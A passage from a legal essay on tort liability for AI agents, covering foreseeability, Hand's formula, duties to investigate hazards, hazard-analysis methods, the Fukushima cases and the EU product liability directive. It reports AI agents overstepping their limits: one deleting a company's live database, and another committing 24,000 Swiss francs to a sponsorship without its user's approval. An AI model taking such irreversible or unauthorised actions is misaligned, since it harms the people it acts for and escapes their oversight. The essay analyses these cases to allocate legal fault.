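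Abungu's proposal would change the law most in states such as New York, where judges look closely at the facts before they recognise a duty. There, the developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this interaction between the agent and the hospital's data, and could win before a jury heard the case. Abungu would have the judge ask only whether the claimant suffered a personal injury through the "misuse, misalignment, or malfunction" of an autonomous agent that the defendant developed. (Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended.) Gabriel Weil has suggested a similarly broad approach to proximate cause.

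Abungu concentrates on duty because a claim that fails on duty never reaches a jury. Kentucky's courts moved away from the fact-specific approach partly because judges were dismissing too many claims. The developer could still argue on breach that it had tested the agent properly, and on scope of liability that the particular injury was not foreseeable.

This is a sensible division of labour, but the proposed category is so broad that foreseeability excludes almost nothing. Misuse, misalignment and malfunction cover nearly every way an agent could hurt someone. The category also includes "any plaintiff", so it would cover someone as far from the accident as Helen Palsgraf was from the dropped parcel. It would be clearer to say that developers of autonomous agents owe a duty not to injure people carelessly, and to discuss foreseeability afterwards.

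The legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to removing foreseeability from duty, partly because people cannot take precautions against something they cannot foresee. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still limit liability at the later stages, and that easier access to court might encourage more transparent designs. But a developer that took every reasonable precaution would more often have to pay for a trial or settlement before it could show this. The proposal also covers only personal injury, so it would not help PocketOS recover the cost of its lost data.

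### How Herbosch and Lior differ

*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without proposing a special rule for AI. Negligence has only ever required the category of harm to be foreseeable, and everyone knows that AI systems make mistakes. The likely effects of a mistake follow from the system's task. A diagnostic tool may produce a wrong diagnosis, and a self-driving car may hit something. In the hospital case, Herbosch would probably choose level 2.

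According to Herbosch, this reasoning works because current systems perform specific tasks, but more autonomous ones might behave so unexpectedly that even the category of harm would be unpredictable. General-purpose agents already fit that assumption poorly, since a court can infer little about what else a coding agent might do from the task it was given. A court could instead derive the categories of harm from what the agent can access. An agent with access to a database may destroy data, and one that controls an operating schedule may delay treatment. This approach would fail only if an agent gained access that nobody could have expected.

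Lior divides AI risks into misuse, malfunction and misalignment, and thinks only misalignment makes foreseeability a serious problem. Experts have repeatedly warned about misalignment, but nobody can say what form it will take in a given product. She argues that courts should describe the risk broadly when they consider proximate cause, because companies know misalignment is inherent in the technology and sell it anyway. Otherwise, companies could use misalignment itself as a defence.

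The argument about knowledge is persuasive, but Lior takes it too far. She cites the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips consumes the earth's resources, and says it shows that catastrophic harm from AI is foreseeable. If a warning that general were enough, every injury caused by any AI would be foreseeable, and proximate cause would no longer limit liability. A warning about misalignment should count for much more when it concerns the same model or the same kind of access that was involved in the accident.

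### Dividing fault among developer, deployer and user

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that broad foreseeability can help establish a duty, but objects that a court cannot use it alone to divide fault. In the hospital case, the developer, the hospital and the employee supervising the schedule could all have foreseen that the agent might rank a patient wrongly. If that is the only test, a court has no reason to assign 80 percent of the fault to one of them and 10 percent to another.

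Abungu's framework partly answers this, because duty is only the first stage. Several people can owe a duty, and the jury then considers what each did about the danger. Herbosch says developers have to build a reasonably reliable system and tell customers how to use it safely, including what it gets wrong. The organisation that deploys it has to choose a suitable system and supervise it with care. Herbosch would sometimes relax the standard for supervisors, because people pay less attention during repetitive work or after too many warnings. In the hospital example, this would shift some of the fault from a tired scheduler to whoever designed a job that depended on constant attention.

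Yao wants courts to look at the log of what people and the agent did, and to ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Had a person given the agent an overall objective?
2. Does a chain of recorded subgoals or actions connect the objective to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as an irreversible one or one affecting other people, without asking for confirmation?

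One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Because Heyneman had chosen the goal but not the means, Yao compares him to a client who hires an independent contractor and is generally not liable for how the contractor does the work. The fault would lie mainly with the companies that let the agent make such a commitment without a spending limit or a request for approval. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent unlimited authority to sign contracts, he would share the blame.

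In the hospital case, the agent was pursuing the hospital's objective and presumably had permission to change the schedule, so the main issue would be the missing confirmation. If the developer offered no way to require a doctor's approval, most of the fault would probably be the developer's. If the developer did offer one and the hospital switched it off to save time, much of the fault would be the hospital's. A jury can understand these facts, so they are a better basis for dividing fault by percentage than foreseeability alone.

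The comparison with contractors is less helpful than the questions. Unlike an independent contractor, an AI agent cannot be sued, and contractor law has no rule that passes the agent's share of liability to the developer. Yao argues that an agent which abandons its objective is like an employee on a "frolic", a private venture for which the employer is not liable. Yao would make the developer strictly liable instead. Lior thinks an AI agent cannot go on a frolic, because it has no private purposes. The courts will have to decide this as a matter of policy.

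A log may also fail to show why the agent ranked one patient below another, and the company being sued may control the log. Yao proposes that missing or selective records should count against whoever was responsible for keeping them.

Lior would solve this problem by making everyone who controlled the agent jointly and severally liable, so that the victim can collect the full damages from any of them. Suppose a jury awards the patient's estate $1 million and finds the developer 60 percent at fault and the hospital 40 percent. The estate could collect the whole sum from the hospital, which would then have to recover $600,000 from the developer. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the hospital would bear that loss, so it has good reason to check a developer's finances and insurance before letting the developer's agent schedule surgery.

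## How far the duty to look for hazards reaches

A company that can foresee that an AI agent might rank patients wrongly still has to decide how much to spend on preventing the mistake and how much on finding out how likely it is. Courts have fairly settled rules about spending on prevention. They have said less about spending on finding out the likelihood, although in two of the best-known American cases on reasonable care, the missing precaution was a way of getting information.

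### Weighing a precaution against the risk

In January 1944, men from the tug *Carroll* adjusted the lines that held a row of barges to a Manhattan pier. The lines gave way, six barges drifted away, and a tanker's propeller punctured one of them, the *Anna C*. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but nobody knew it was leaking, because its attendant had gone ashore the evening before. The barge sank with its cargo of flour.

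The judge, Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is careless if

B < P × L

Hand didn't put any numbers into his formula. He reasoned that crews were constantly moving barges around the harbour in wartime, hurrying through short January days, so somebody was likely to do it badly. But he also wrote that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He required an attendant only during daylight working hours, and allowed absences even then if there was a good excuse. This attendant had been gone for 21 hours and had made up a story about it. The owner therefore had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking, but recovered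 in full for the damage from the collision itself, which an attendant could not have prevented.

The formula counts only the risk that the precaution would remove. A device that halves a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 million loss is worth $50,000 a year, not $100,000. The probability also has to be the one that the defendant should have seen beforehand, as Kamin and Rachlinski stress. Their flood experiment showed how hard it is for people who know the outcome to estimate that probability.

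British safety law often requires more. In 1949 the Court of Appeal decided *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a claim by the widow of a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed on him. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required a mine's owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner could escape liability only by proving that doing so was not "reasonably practicable", as the legal charity CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains. The Board argued that shoring up the road would have been prohibitively expensive, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*.

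Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The owner has a defence only if there is "a gross disproportion between them" and the risk is insignificant by comparison. The Board had apparently never made this comparison. According to an encyclopaedia entry on *Edwards v National Coal Board*, only some of the Board's roads needed support, and it had not weighed the cost of supporting those.

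Suppose a guard rail costs £150,000 a year and would prevent an expected loss of £100,000. Hand's formula would not require it, but Asquith's test probably would, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. The Health and Safety Executive has historically told companies to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate, according to *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* in the trade magazine SHP. There is no fixed ratio for gross disproportion, though at the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s the regulator suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers. SHP also reports that Lord Mance objected to the test in *Baker*, a later case about noisy factories, as an unjustified addition to the words of the statute.

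The burden of proof may matter more than the ratio. In an ordinary negligence claim, the claimant has to show that a precaution was worth taking, but in *Edwards* the mine's owner had to show that it was not. An owner who had never made that calculation had no evidence to offer.

### Small risks and industry custom

Under both tests, courts weigh the burden of a precaution against the risk, so a precaution that imposes no burden is required even against a very small risk. The fire in Sydney Harbour that led to *The Wagon Mound (No. 1)* also damaged two ships, whose owners brought a separate claim, *Overseas Tankship (UK) Ltd v Miller Steamship Co Pty* (1966), known as *The Wagon Mound (No. 2)*.

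In the first case, the judge had found that nobody could reasonably have known that the oil would burn on water. In the second, the evidence showed that the ship's engineer ought to have known that it could, and probably also that such a fire had happened before. The findings differed partly because Morts Dock, the first claimant, had little reason to prove that a fire was foreseeable. Its own welders had set the oil alight, so the argument could have defeated its claim.

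Lord Reid accepted that such a fire would start only in "very exceptional circumstances". But a vigilant engineer would have noticed the leak early, and stopping it would have cost nothing. Discharging the oil was also an offence and wasted expensive fuel. A reasonable person may ignore a "far-fetched" risk, but needs a valid reason, such as considerable expense, to neglect a risk that is small but real. Reid applied this to any risk that a person "knows or ought to know" is real, so constructive knowledge is part of the test for breach.

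This reasoning is demanding for software companies, because many of their precautions take little effort. Railway, the cloud company in the PocketOS case, could see without knowing how often an AI agent deletes the wrong data that its API needed the same deletion delay as its website.

Companies often reply that nobody else in their industry took the precaution either. Hand dealt with that argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges from Virginia to New York passed the Delaware Breakwater, a sheltered anchorage, in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost a barge.

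The weather bureau broadcast forecasts at 10 a.m. and 10 p.m. Four other tows had put in at the breakwater after hearing the morning forecast or something like it. The two tugs had heard neither broadcast, because the only radios on board belonged to the crews and did not work. Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)* reproduces Hand's account of the evening forecast, which predicted winds "becoming fresh to strong". Hand admitted that this "scarcely foretold a gale" of 40 to 50 miles an hour, but thought that a prudent master who heard it would have taken shelter. He gave particular weight to the four tows that did so, whose masters had decided before the storm and so could not have been influenced by hindsight.

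In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand held tugs liable for lacking radios, even though only one shipping line supplied them. In a passage that the economist Whitney excerpts for students, Hand writes that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that "Courts must in the end say what is required". American courts still rely on the decision. Go Syfert counts 381 citations, including one in the litigation over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

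A working radio would have helped the barges only by informing the masters about the weather, just as an attendant on the *Anna C* would have told the tug crews about the leak. Hand treated the failure to obtain information like any other missing precaution, so his formula should apply to a safety study too.

### When a company has to pay for a study

Suppose a chemical company suspects that a storage site could flood. Flood protection would cost 2 million a year and eliminate the danger, and a flood would cost 500 million. The company's engineers think there is a 10 percent chance that the site is exposed, in which case the yearly risk of a flood is 1 in 50. Otherwise the risk is zero.

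On present knowledge, the yearly probability of a flood is 10 percent of 1 in 50, or 1 in 500. The expected loss is therefore 1 million a year, less than the 2 million cost of protection. Under Hand's formula, the company may leave the site as it is.

It could also pay 100,000 for a study that would settle whether the site is exposed. The table shows the expected cost of each choice in the first year.

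| Choice | If the site is exposed (10%) | If it is not (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 million | 0 | 1 million |
| Build the protection without a study | 2 million | 2 million | 2 million |
| Study first, and protect only if necessary | 2.1 million | 0.1 million | 0.3 million |

The study costs 100,000 and saves 8 million in one case out of ten, or 800,000 on average. If the company skips the study and the site floods, the company was careless in not looking for the hazard. Its failure to build flood protection was not itself careless, because a reasonable company with the same information would not have built it.

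A company can be obliged to investigate a hazard on much weaker suspicion than would oblige it to protect against it. With these figures, the company must provide the protection without any study once the chance of exposure reaches 20 percent, but it must commission the study from 1.25 percent, because the study then saves 100,000 on average. "We had no solid evidence" may therefore be a good defence to the claim that the company should have built a wall, but not to the claim that it should have commissioned a survey.

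The duty does not extend to every danger a company can imagine. A company can imagine thousands, and if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real, studying one saves only 800 on average. Something has to single a danger out, such as a precursor event, a complaint or a warning from a competent body. A study also has no value if it could not change anyone's decision. For example, if the flood protection cost 12 million a year, Hand's formula would not require it even at a site that was certainly exposed. But an imperfect study can be worth the money. One that missed half of the exposed sites would still save 400,000 on average, four times its cost.

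In a real case, nobody will have written down "10 percent", and each side's expert will choose a figure that favors that side. The calculation is still useful because it shows which facts matter: the cost of the inquiry, what prompted it, and what the company would have had to do if the inquiry revealed a hazard.

### How hazard analysis is done

Engineers use hazard analysis to search a whole system for dangers before they suspect any particular one. Three methods are especially common or influential. Each finds some kinds of hazard more easily than others, so to know what a competent search would have revealed, an investigator has to ask which method the engineers should have used.

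A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is the usual method of looking for hazards in chemical plants. The British company ICI developed it in the 1960s. People who know the plant meet for days or weeks with a leader and a note-taker.

1. The team divides the plant's drawings into sections, such as a pipe or a tower.
2. It writes down what each section is supposed to do.
3. It combines a guide word, such as "no", "more", "less" or "reverse", with a quantity such as flow, pressure or level.
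4. For every combination that makes sense, it asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow and which safeguards exist.
5. If the safeguards look inadequate, it records an action and names someone to carry it out.

A team working through the guide words for a distillation tower like the one at Texas City would come to "more level" and ask what happens if liquid keeps rising. The causes include a closed outlet valve and a faulty level instrument, and the consequence is that liquid flows out through the relief valves. Such a team should have identified overfilling as a hazard even though the industry's design guide left it out.

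HAZOP is based on the assumption that the plant is safe as long as it runs as designed, so it can miss a bad design. Teams usually consider one deviation at a time and may overlook two that happen together. They also work from drawings, which may not show trailers parked beside a blowdown drum.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts instead. The US military adopted it in the late 1940s. Engineers list every component and every way it could fail, then trace each failure's effect on neighbouring parts and on the whole system. In a common version, they score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. After changing the design, they score the failures again.

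In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the entry for the gauge on Tank 912 at Buncefield would read "sticks", followed by "reading stays constant while the tank fills, and neither alarm sounds", which is what happened. An FMEA of the switch would have listed the lever dropping out of position. But analysts normally write each entry as if everything else works, so the entries for the gauge and the switch would each name the other as the safeguard. The method also finds little when no part fails, as with Boeing's flight-control software. The scoring can also mislead, because a rare fault that would kill people (10 × 1 × 6) gets the same score, 60, as a common nuisance (3 × 5 × 4).

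System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses the same model of control as CAST, but before an accident instead of after one. The deletion of PocketOS's database illustrates how STPA's four steps would apply to an AI agent.

1. Define the losses and hazards. Here the loss is customers' bookings, and the hazard is that live data is erased with no usable copy.
2. Draw the control structure. The user instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the cloud company's API, and the API changes the stored data. Feedback should travel back the other way.
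3. Find the unsafe control actions. Analysts ask when a command would be dangerous if somebody gave it, failed to give it, gave it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stopped it too soon or let it run too long. "Delete volume" is unsafe if the volume holds live data, or if it comes before a backup has finished.
4. Work out how each one could come about. The agent might believe that the command affects only a test copy, or it might find a token with more power than the task needs.

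An analyst could have written both of those scenarios without understanding the model's internal workings, because writing them only requires asking what would happen if the agent sent the command, not predicting why it would. This weakens the argument that harm from an opaque model is unforeseeable.

STPA does not produce probabilities, so it cannot supply the P in Hand's formula. It tends to produce a long list of scenarios, and somebody still has to decide which ones are worth spending money to prevent. It also depends on how complete the analysts make the control structure. If they leave out a test environment's connection to the internet, they will not consider what an agent might do with that connection.

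A defendant may argue that its industry relied on FMEA and had not adopted STPA. Industry custom is relevant evidence, but under *The T.J. Hooper* it is not conclusive, especially for a company whose product is mostly software.

### The warnings before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off northeastern Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The main reactor buildings stood 10 metres above sea level, and the water around them reached heights of up to about 15 metres. The flooding disabled the backup generators and electrical equipment, so the cooling failed and three reactors melted down.

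The plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had specific grounds to suspect a tsunami hazard. In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, a government body, published an assessment of the trench off Japan's Pacific coast. It estimated a roughly 20 percent chance that a magnitude 8 earthquake of the type that causes unusually large tsunamis would occur somewhere along the trench within 30 years. The chance for any one stretch, including the one off Fukushima, was about 6 percent.

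A weakness of the assessment was that the experts knew of only three such earthquakes in 400 years, none of which had certainly happened off Fukushima. They assumed that one could happen anywhere along the trench because its structure is similar throughout, but some seismologists disagreed. In 2003 the Headquarters graded its confidence in the location and the probability as C, the second lowest of four grades. Power companies used a method, published by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers in 2002, that did not place such an earthquake off Fukushima. TEPCO had used it to calculate a maximum tsunami height of 5.7 metres.

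A month after the assessment appeared, the nuclear regulator asked TEPCO to calculate what an earthquake off Fukushima would do to the plant. TEPCO's staff objected, and the regulator dropped the request. The company did the calculation only in 2008, during a review of earthquake safety. It assumed that a fault like the one that had caused a disastrous tsunami farther north in 1896 lay off Fukushima, and calculated a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the site.

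In June 2008, TEPCO staff showed the 15.7-metre tsunami figure to Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division. They discussed a sea wall that might cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years. At the end of July, Muto decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study whether the assumption behind the figure was sound. TEPCO took no interim measures at the plant against a tsunami of that size. It reported the figure to the regulator on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake.

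Hand's formula can be used to estimate roughly how much precaution was justified after the warning. A 6 percent chance of such an earthquake over 30 years is about 1 in 500 a year. If a sceptical manager gave the assessment only a one in four chance of being right, the yearly risk would be 1 in 2,000. The Japanese government estimates that the accident cost more than 20 trillion yen, so the expected loss was about 10 billion yen a year. Nobody had that cost estimate in 2008, and not every such earthquake would have caused a meltdown. But even a tenth of that expected loss, 1 billion yen a year, would have justified watertight doors and a generator on higher ground.

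Japanese courts have considered the same assessment and estimate many times and reached different conclusions. The cases were claims by evacuees against the state and TEPCO, a prosecution of three former executives, and a shareholders' suit.

| Date | Court and case | Was the warning firm enough? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Maebashi District Court, evacuees | Yes | State and TEPCO liable |
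| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court, prosecution | Not to require a shutdown | Three executives acquitted |
| September 2020 | Sendai High Court, evacuees | Yes | State and TEPCO liable |
| January 2021 | Tokyo High Court, appeal from Maebashi | No | State not liable |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court, evacuees | Did not decide | State not liable |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court, shareholders | Yes | Four executives owe TEPCO 13.3 trillion yen |
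| March 2025 | Supreme Court, prosecution | No | Acquittals of the two surviving defendants final |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court, shareholders | No | Award against the executives overturned |

The courts disagreed partly about the science. Those that found the warning firm enough emphasised that the government had set up the Headquarters to produce such assessments and that leading seismologists had contributed. The others emphasised the C grades, the lack of a known precedent off Fukushima and the engineers' different method.

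The courts also considered different precautions. In the criminal case, the prosecution argued that the executives should have stopped the plant until it was safe. Because shutting down a large power station is extremely expensive, the Tokyo District Court looked for a correspondingly firm warning and did not find one. The judges who ordered the executives to pay in July 2022 considered a cheaper measure, making the main buildings and important equipment rooms watertight, and found the warning strong enough to justify it. In 2025 the Tokyo High Court considered a shutdown again and reached the opposite result from the 2022 judgment. These judgments are easier to reconcile than they look, because a warning can be strong enough to justify waterproofing a plant but too weak to justify closing it.

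The Supreme Court avoided the question of foreseeability in the evacuees' case. By three votes to one, it held that the accident would probably have happened even if the state had ordered TEPCO to act. The earthquake was much larger than the one in the assessment, and the water came over the eastern side of the site, where a wall based on the 2008 estimate would have given less protection. Justice Mamoru Miura dissented, arguing that the state should also have required watertight buildings. His argument seems stronger, because a company that knows its estimate is uncertain has a good reason not to depend on a wall built to exactly that estimate.

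Asking the engineers for a second opinion was not careless in itself, but a danger continues while it is being studied, and after two and a half years this study had still not led to any protection. The owner of Tokai No. 2, a nuclear plant farther down the coast, had raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps after the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate in 2007. The work was not quite complete in March 2011, but two of the plant's three emergency generators kept running. Like the four tows at the Delaware Breakwater, the wall at Tokai is evidence of what someone in a similar position thought worth doing before anybody knew the outcome.

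### Whether liability discourages looking

The cases against TEPCO's executives centred on the 15.7-metre estimate. A cynical manager might conclude that the executives would have been legally safer if TEPCO had never commissioned it.

Rane raises a similar worry about AI in *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026). Ordinary people cannot be expected to foresee what an AI system will do, because its mistakes are so unlike human ones. In one of Rane's examples, a program that seemed to recognise wolves had learned to recognise snow. Developers could find such faults with enough time and money, but Rane argues that they have the least incentive to look, since they gain little from testing thoroughly and publishing bad results. If liability depends on what a developer foresaw, developers also benefit from not knowing about the faults.

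Courts use constructive knowledge to deal with failures to look for hazards. Rane also relies on it, asking whether developers "should ... have known". As at Texas City, how well this works depends on whether claimants can prove what a study would have found had it been done.

In the flood example, suppose the company cares only about its own costs and pays for a flood only if the victims win in court. If it does the study and acts on the result, it spends 300,000 on average. If it does not look, its expected loss is 1 million multiplied by the victims' chance of winning. As a rough threshold, looking is cheaper only if that chance is above 30 percent. Victims of a flooded chemical site could probably exceed it, because an expert can survey the land afterwards. Victims of an AI agent may find this much harder if the developer has replaced the model, kept no logs or refuses access.

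Rane proposes shifting the burden of proof to developers. Courts would presume that AI behaviour is less predictable than human behaviour, and that developers should keep AI out of decisions that could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut these presumptions with published analyses of the model's behaviour, independent tests on a representative sample of real uses, data and code that outsiders can check, and a new review for each new use. Courts would also ask whether anyone had removed unpleasant examples from the results.

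Shifting the burden of proof is sensible, and *Edwards* shows that courts can manage it. A developer that had never tested its agent would be in the Coal Board's position, with no evidence to weigh. The second presumption is much harder to defend, because it compares AI with perfection. If an agent schedules operations more safely than tired staff do, a rule that excludes it by default could lead to deaths.

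The factual part of the argument is weaker. Rane gives no data on how much developers test or how liability affects them. Rane says the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish no analyses of how their models could go wrong, but all three publish reports on safety tests when they release major models. It would be fairer to complain that they choose what to test and what to publish. Rane also calls the precise cause of Uber's fatal crash in Tempe unclear, although the NTSB had reconstructed in detail how the software failed to recognise the pedestrian.

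Rane suggests that a company that publishes data on its cars' failures around pedestrians might bear less responsibility for later accidents, because publication made the danger more foreseeable. That could be fair to a customer who read the warning and bought the car anyway, but it would be unfair to a pedestrian, who has no reason to read it and no way to avoid the car. Publishing a known danger should protect a developer from the charge of concealment, but the developer should still be open to the charge of leaving the danger in place.

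A duty to test also needs a limit. Rane imagines a hiring program that rejects student athletes, redheads and people from one postcode. Nobody can test for every such combination, but a developer could check whether small, irrelevant changes to an application alter the result. This would catch many of these faults without anyone having to predict them.

### Who should look for what in an AI supply chain

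Several companies usually stand between the people who train a model and the person it harms, and each can say that looking for hazards was someone else's job. Fraser and Suzor address this problem in *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025). They use the engineering theory of system safety to argue that a hazard in AI is a set of social and technical conditions, not a single wrong output with a single technical cause. These conditions include what the system allows people to do, where they use it and how the organisations around it work. What is reasonably foreseeable and what counts as reasonable care then differ between participants.

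This makes negligence easier to apply. A claimant may never be able to explain why a model produced one bad answer, but can use ordinary documents to show that a hospital let an agent postpone urgent operations without a doctor's approval. For the hospital's scheduling agent, Fraser and Suzor's approach might divide the work like this.

| Participant | What it is best placed to look for | A reasonable way to look |
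|---|---|---|
| Developer of the underlying model | General tendencies, such as guessing or acting without permission | Test the model across many tasks and collect reports of incidents |
| Company that builds the scheduling agent | Dangerous combinations of instructions, tools and access | Carry out an STPA and test the whole product |
| Hospital | Local records, staffing and emergency procedures | Run the agent beside human schedulers before relying on it |
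| Person supervising the schedule | Results that look wrong on the day | Check urgent cases and report mistakes |

Cost supports this division. If testing for a general tendency costs 200,000, one test by the developer is far cheaper than separate tests by the 1,000 hospitals that use the model, which would cost 200 million in total. The developer cannot test each hospital's records, because it has never seen them. The supervisor can see individual results but lacks the time and information to search for hidden faults, so a court should expect much less of that person.

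Any such division can miss a hazard that arises between two participants' areas. At Buncefield, the switch's manufacturer knew what the padlock was for, but the contractor did not. Similarly, a developer may know that its model handles unfamiliar abbreviations badly, while the hospital knows that its staff use one to mark urgent patients. Neither has foreseen that the model might misread the mark, and more testing within its own area might not help. The developer has to tell the hospital about the model's weaknesses, and the hospital has to tell the developer how it will use the agent. A phone call might be enough, and because it takes so little effort, failing to make it is very hard to justify under Hand's formula.

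## Liability for harms nobody could foresee

Suppose a developer's engineers carry out a competent hazard analysis, test the agent on the customer's own records and find no precursor event anywhere in the industry. The agent then injures a stranger in a way that no expert had imagined, even in general terms. A negligence claim would fail because nobody was careless, and the injured person would bear the whole loss. Abungu's reform would not help, because it would make a duty easier to establish but still require a breach.

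Harms that nobody could foresee are probably rare. At Texas City, Buncefield and PocketOS, somebody could have seen the general danger. A more common problem is that reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to outsiders. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework in that situation, since a developer may know that some harm will happen and still not be careless.

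Some argue that the maker should pay for unforeseeable harm because it chose the activity, profits from it and can spread the cost over its customers, none of which is true of the victim. Others object that nobody can take precautions against an unknown danger, so the payment will not prevent the accident, and that a lawsuit is an expensive way to provide insurance. Most versions of strict liability still depend partly on what people could foresee, so it does not fully settle the matter in the victim's favour.

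### From a Lancashire reservoir to the *Restatement*

In 1860 two mill owners, John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks, hired contractors to build a reservoir in Lancashire. The contractors found disused mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. When water filled the reservoir, it burst through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. The owners had not been careless themselves.

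The defendants in *Rylands v Fletcher* had to pay for harm they could not have foreseen. Justice Blackburn held in 1866 that someone who collects on their land anything likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". The House of Lords agreed in 1868, though Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land, a term whose meaning judges have disputed ever since.

American courts turned the idea into a rule about dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Under section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it meets two conditions:

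1. It creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
2. It is not in common usage.

The first condition limits strict liability to dangers that negligence law cannot deal with. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic, flammable chemical leaked from a rail car near Chicago, and the railway wanted the chemical's manufacturer to pay without proof of carelessness. Judge Richard Posner refused because careful maintenance of the car would have prevented the leak. He thought strict liability was useful mainly where care is not enough to prevent harm, because it then gives people a reason to move the activity, change it or do less of it.

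### How foreseeability returns

The best English example is *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather*, which the House of Lords decided in December 1993. Workers at a tannery near Cambridge used a solvent to degrease skins, and until 1976 they regularly spilled small amounts. The solvent seeped through the concrete floor into the chalk below and travelled 1.3 miles to a borehole that supplied drinking water. Tests in 1983 found more solvent in the water than new European rules would allow, and the water company spent nearly £1 million on another source.

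Lord Goff considered storing that much solvent an almost classic non-natural use of land, so the water company seemed to have a good claim under *Rylands*. It lost because nobody at the tannery could reasonably have foreseen the damage. A sensible supervisor might have worried that fumes from a large spill would overcome someone, but would have expected small spills to evaporate. Lord Goff held that the claimant must show that the type of damage was foreseeable. If it was, the defendant is liable even if no amount of care would have prevented the escape.

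Goff also refused to make the tannery pay for solvent that kept seeping into the water after the danger became known, since by then the tannery could no longer control it. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers could not easily use that argument, because it can switch the model off.

The *Restatement* includes foreseeability in its first condition for strict liability, and its risk standard then limits which injuries count. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting more than two miles away frightened the mother mink on a farm in Washington state, and they killed their young. Blasting is the standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity, but the state's Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because the young mink were not killed by flying debris or shock waves, the hazards that make blasting so dangerous.

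These rules therefore help people injured by a known danger even though everyone took care. They do little for the stranger in the opening example, who was injured by a danger nobody had recognised.

### Product liability in the European Union

A 1985 directive made producers in the European Community liable for defective products without proof of negligence. Directive 2024/2853 replaces it for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The definition of a product now includes software, and the recitals make clear that this covers AI systems. The main exception is free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

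A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers the product's reasonably foreseeable uses and the effect of any ability to keep learning after its release. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but several rules make this easier.

- **Disclosure.** Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
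- **Broken safety rules and obvious malfunctions.** The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- **Complexity.** If a claimant still faces excessive difficulty because of technical complexity, showing that a defect or causal link is likely can be enough for the court to presume it.

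The defendant can rebut each presumption. In the hospital case, the patient's estate might never find out why the scheduling agent ranked a heart patient below less urgent ones. The estate could ask for the logs, and if the developer refused, the developer would have to prove that the agent was safe.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. PocketOS therefore could not claim for the loss of its booking records, nor could Hugging Face claim for the attack on its systems. Each country's own law still governs fault-based claims, because the European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025.

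Each member state has to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, so the country where a claim arises matters. If a state misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company. The state's courts would interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could, and the victim might have a claim against the state for its delay. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists the national measures each government has notified, so readers can check it before relying on any of the new presumptions. Products already on the market by the deadline stay under the old rules, although a substantial update can count as a new release.

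#### The development-risk defence

A producer can escape liability under the EU directive by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This development-risk defence covers harm that nobody could foresee and leaves the loss with the victim. Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg chose not to allow the defence at all. The new directive lets states keep such exclusions, or add new ones for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies them.

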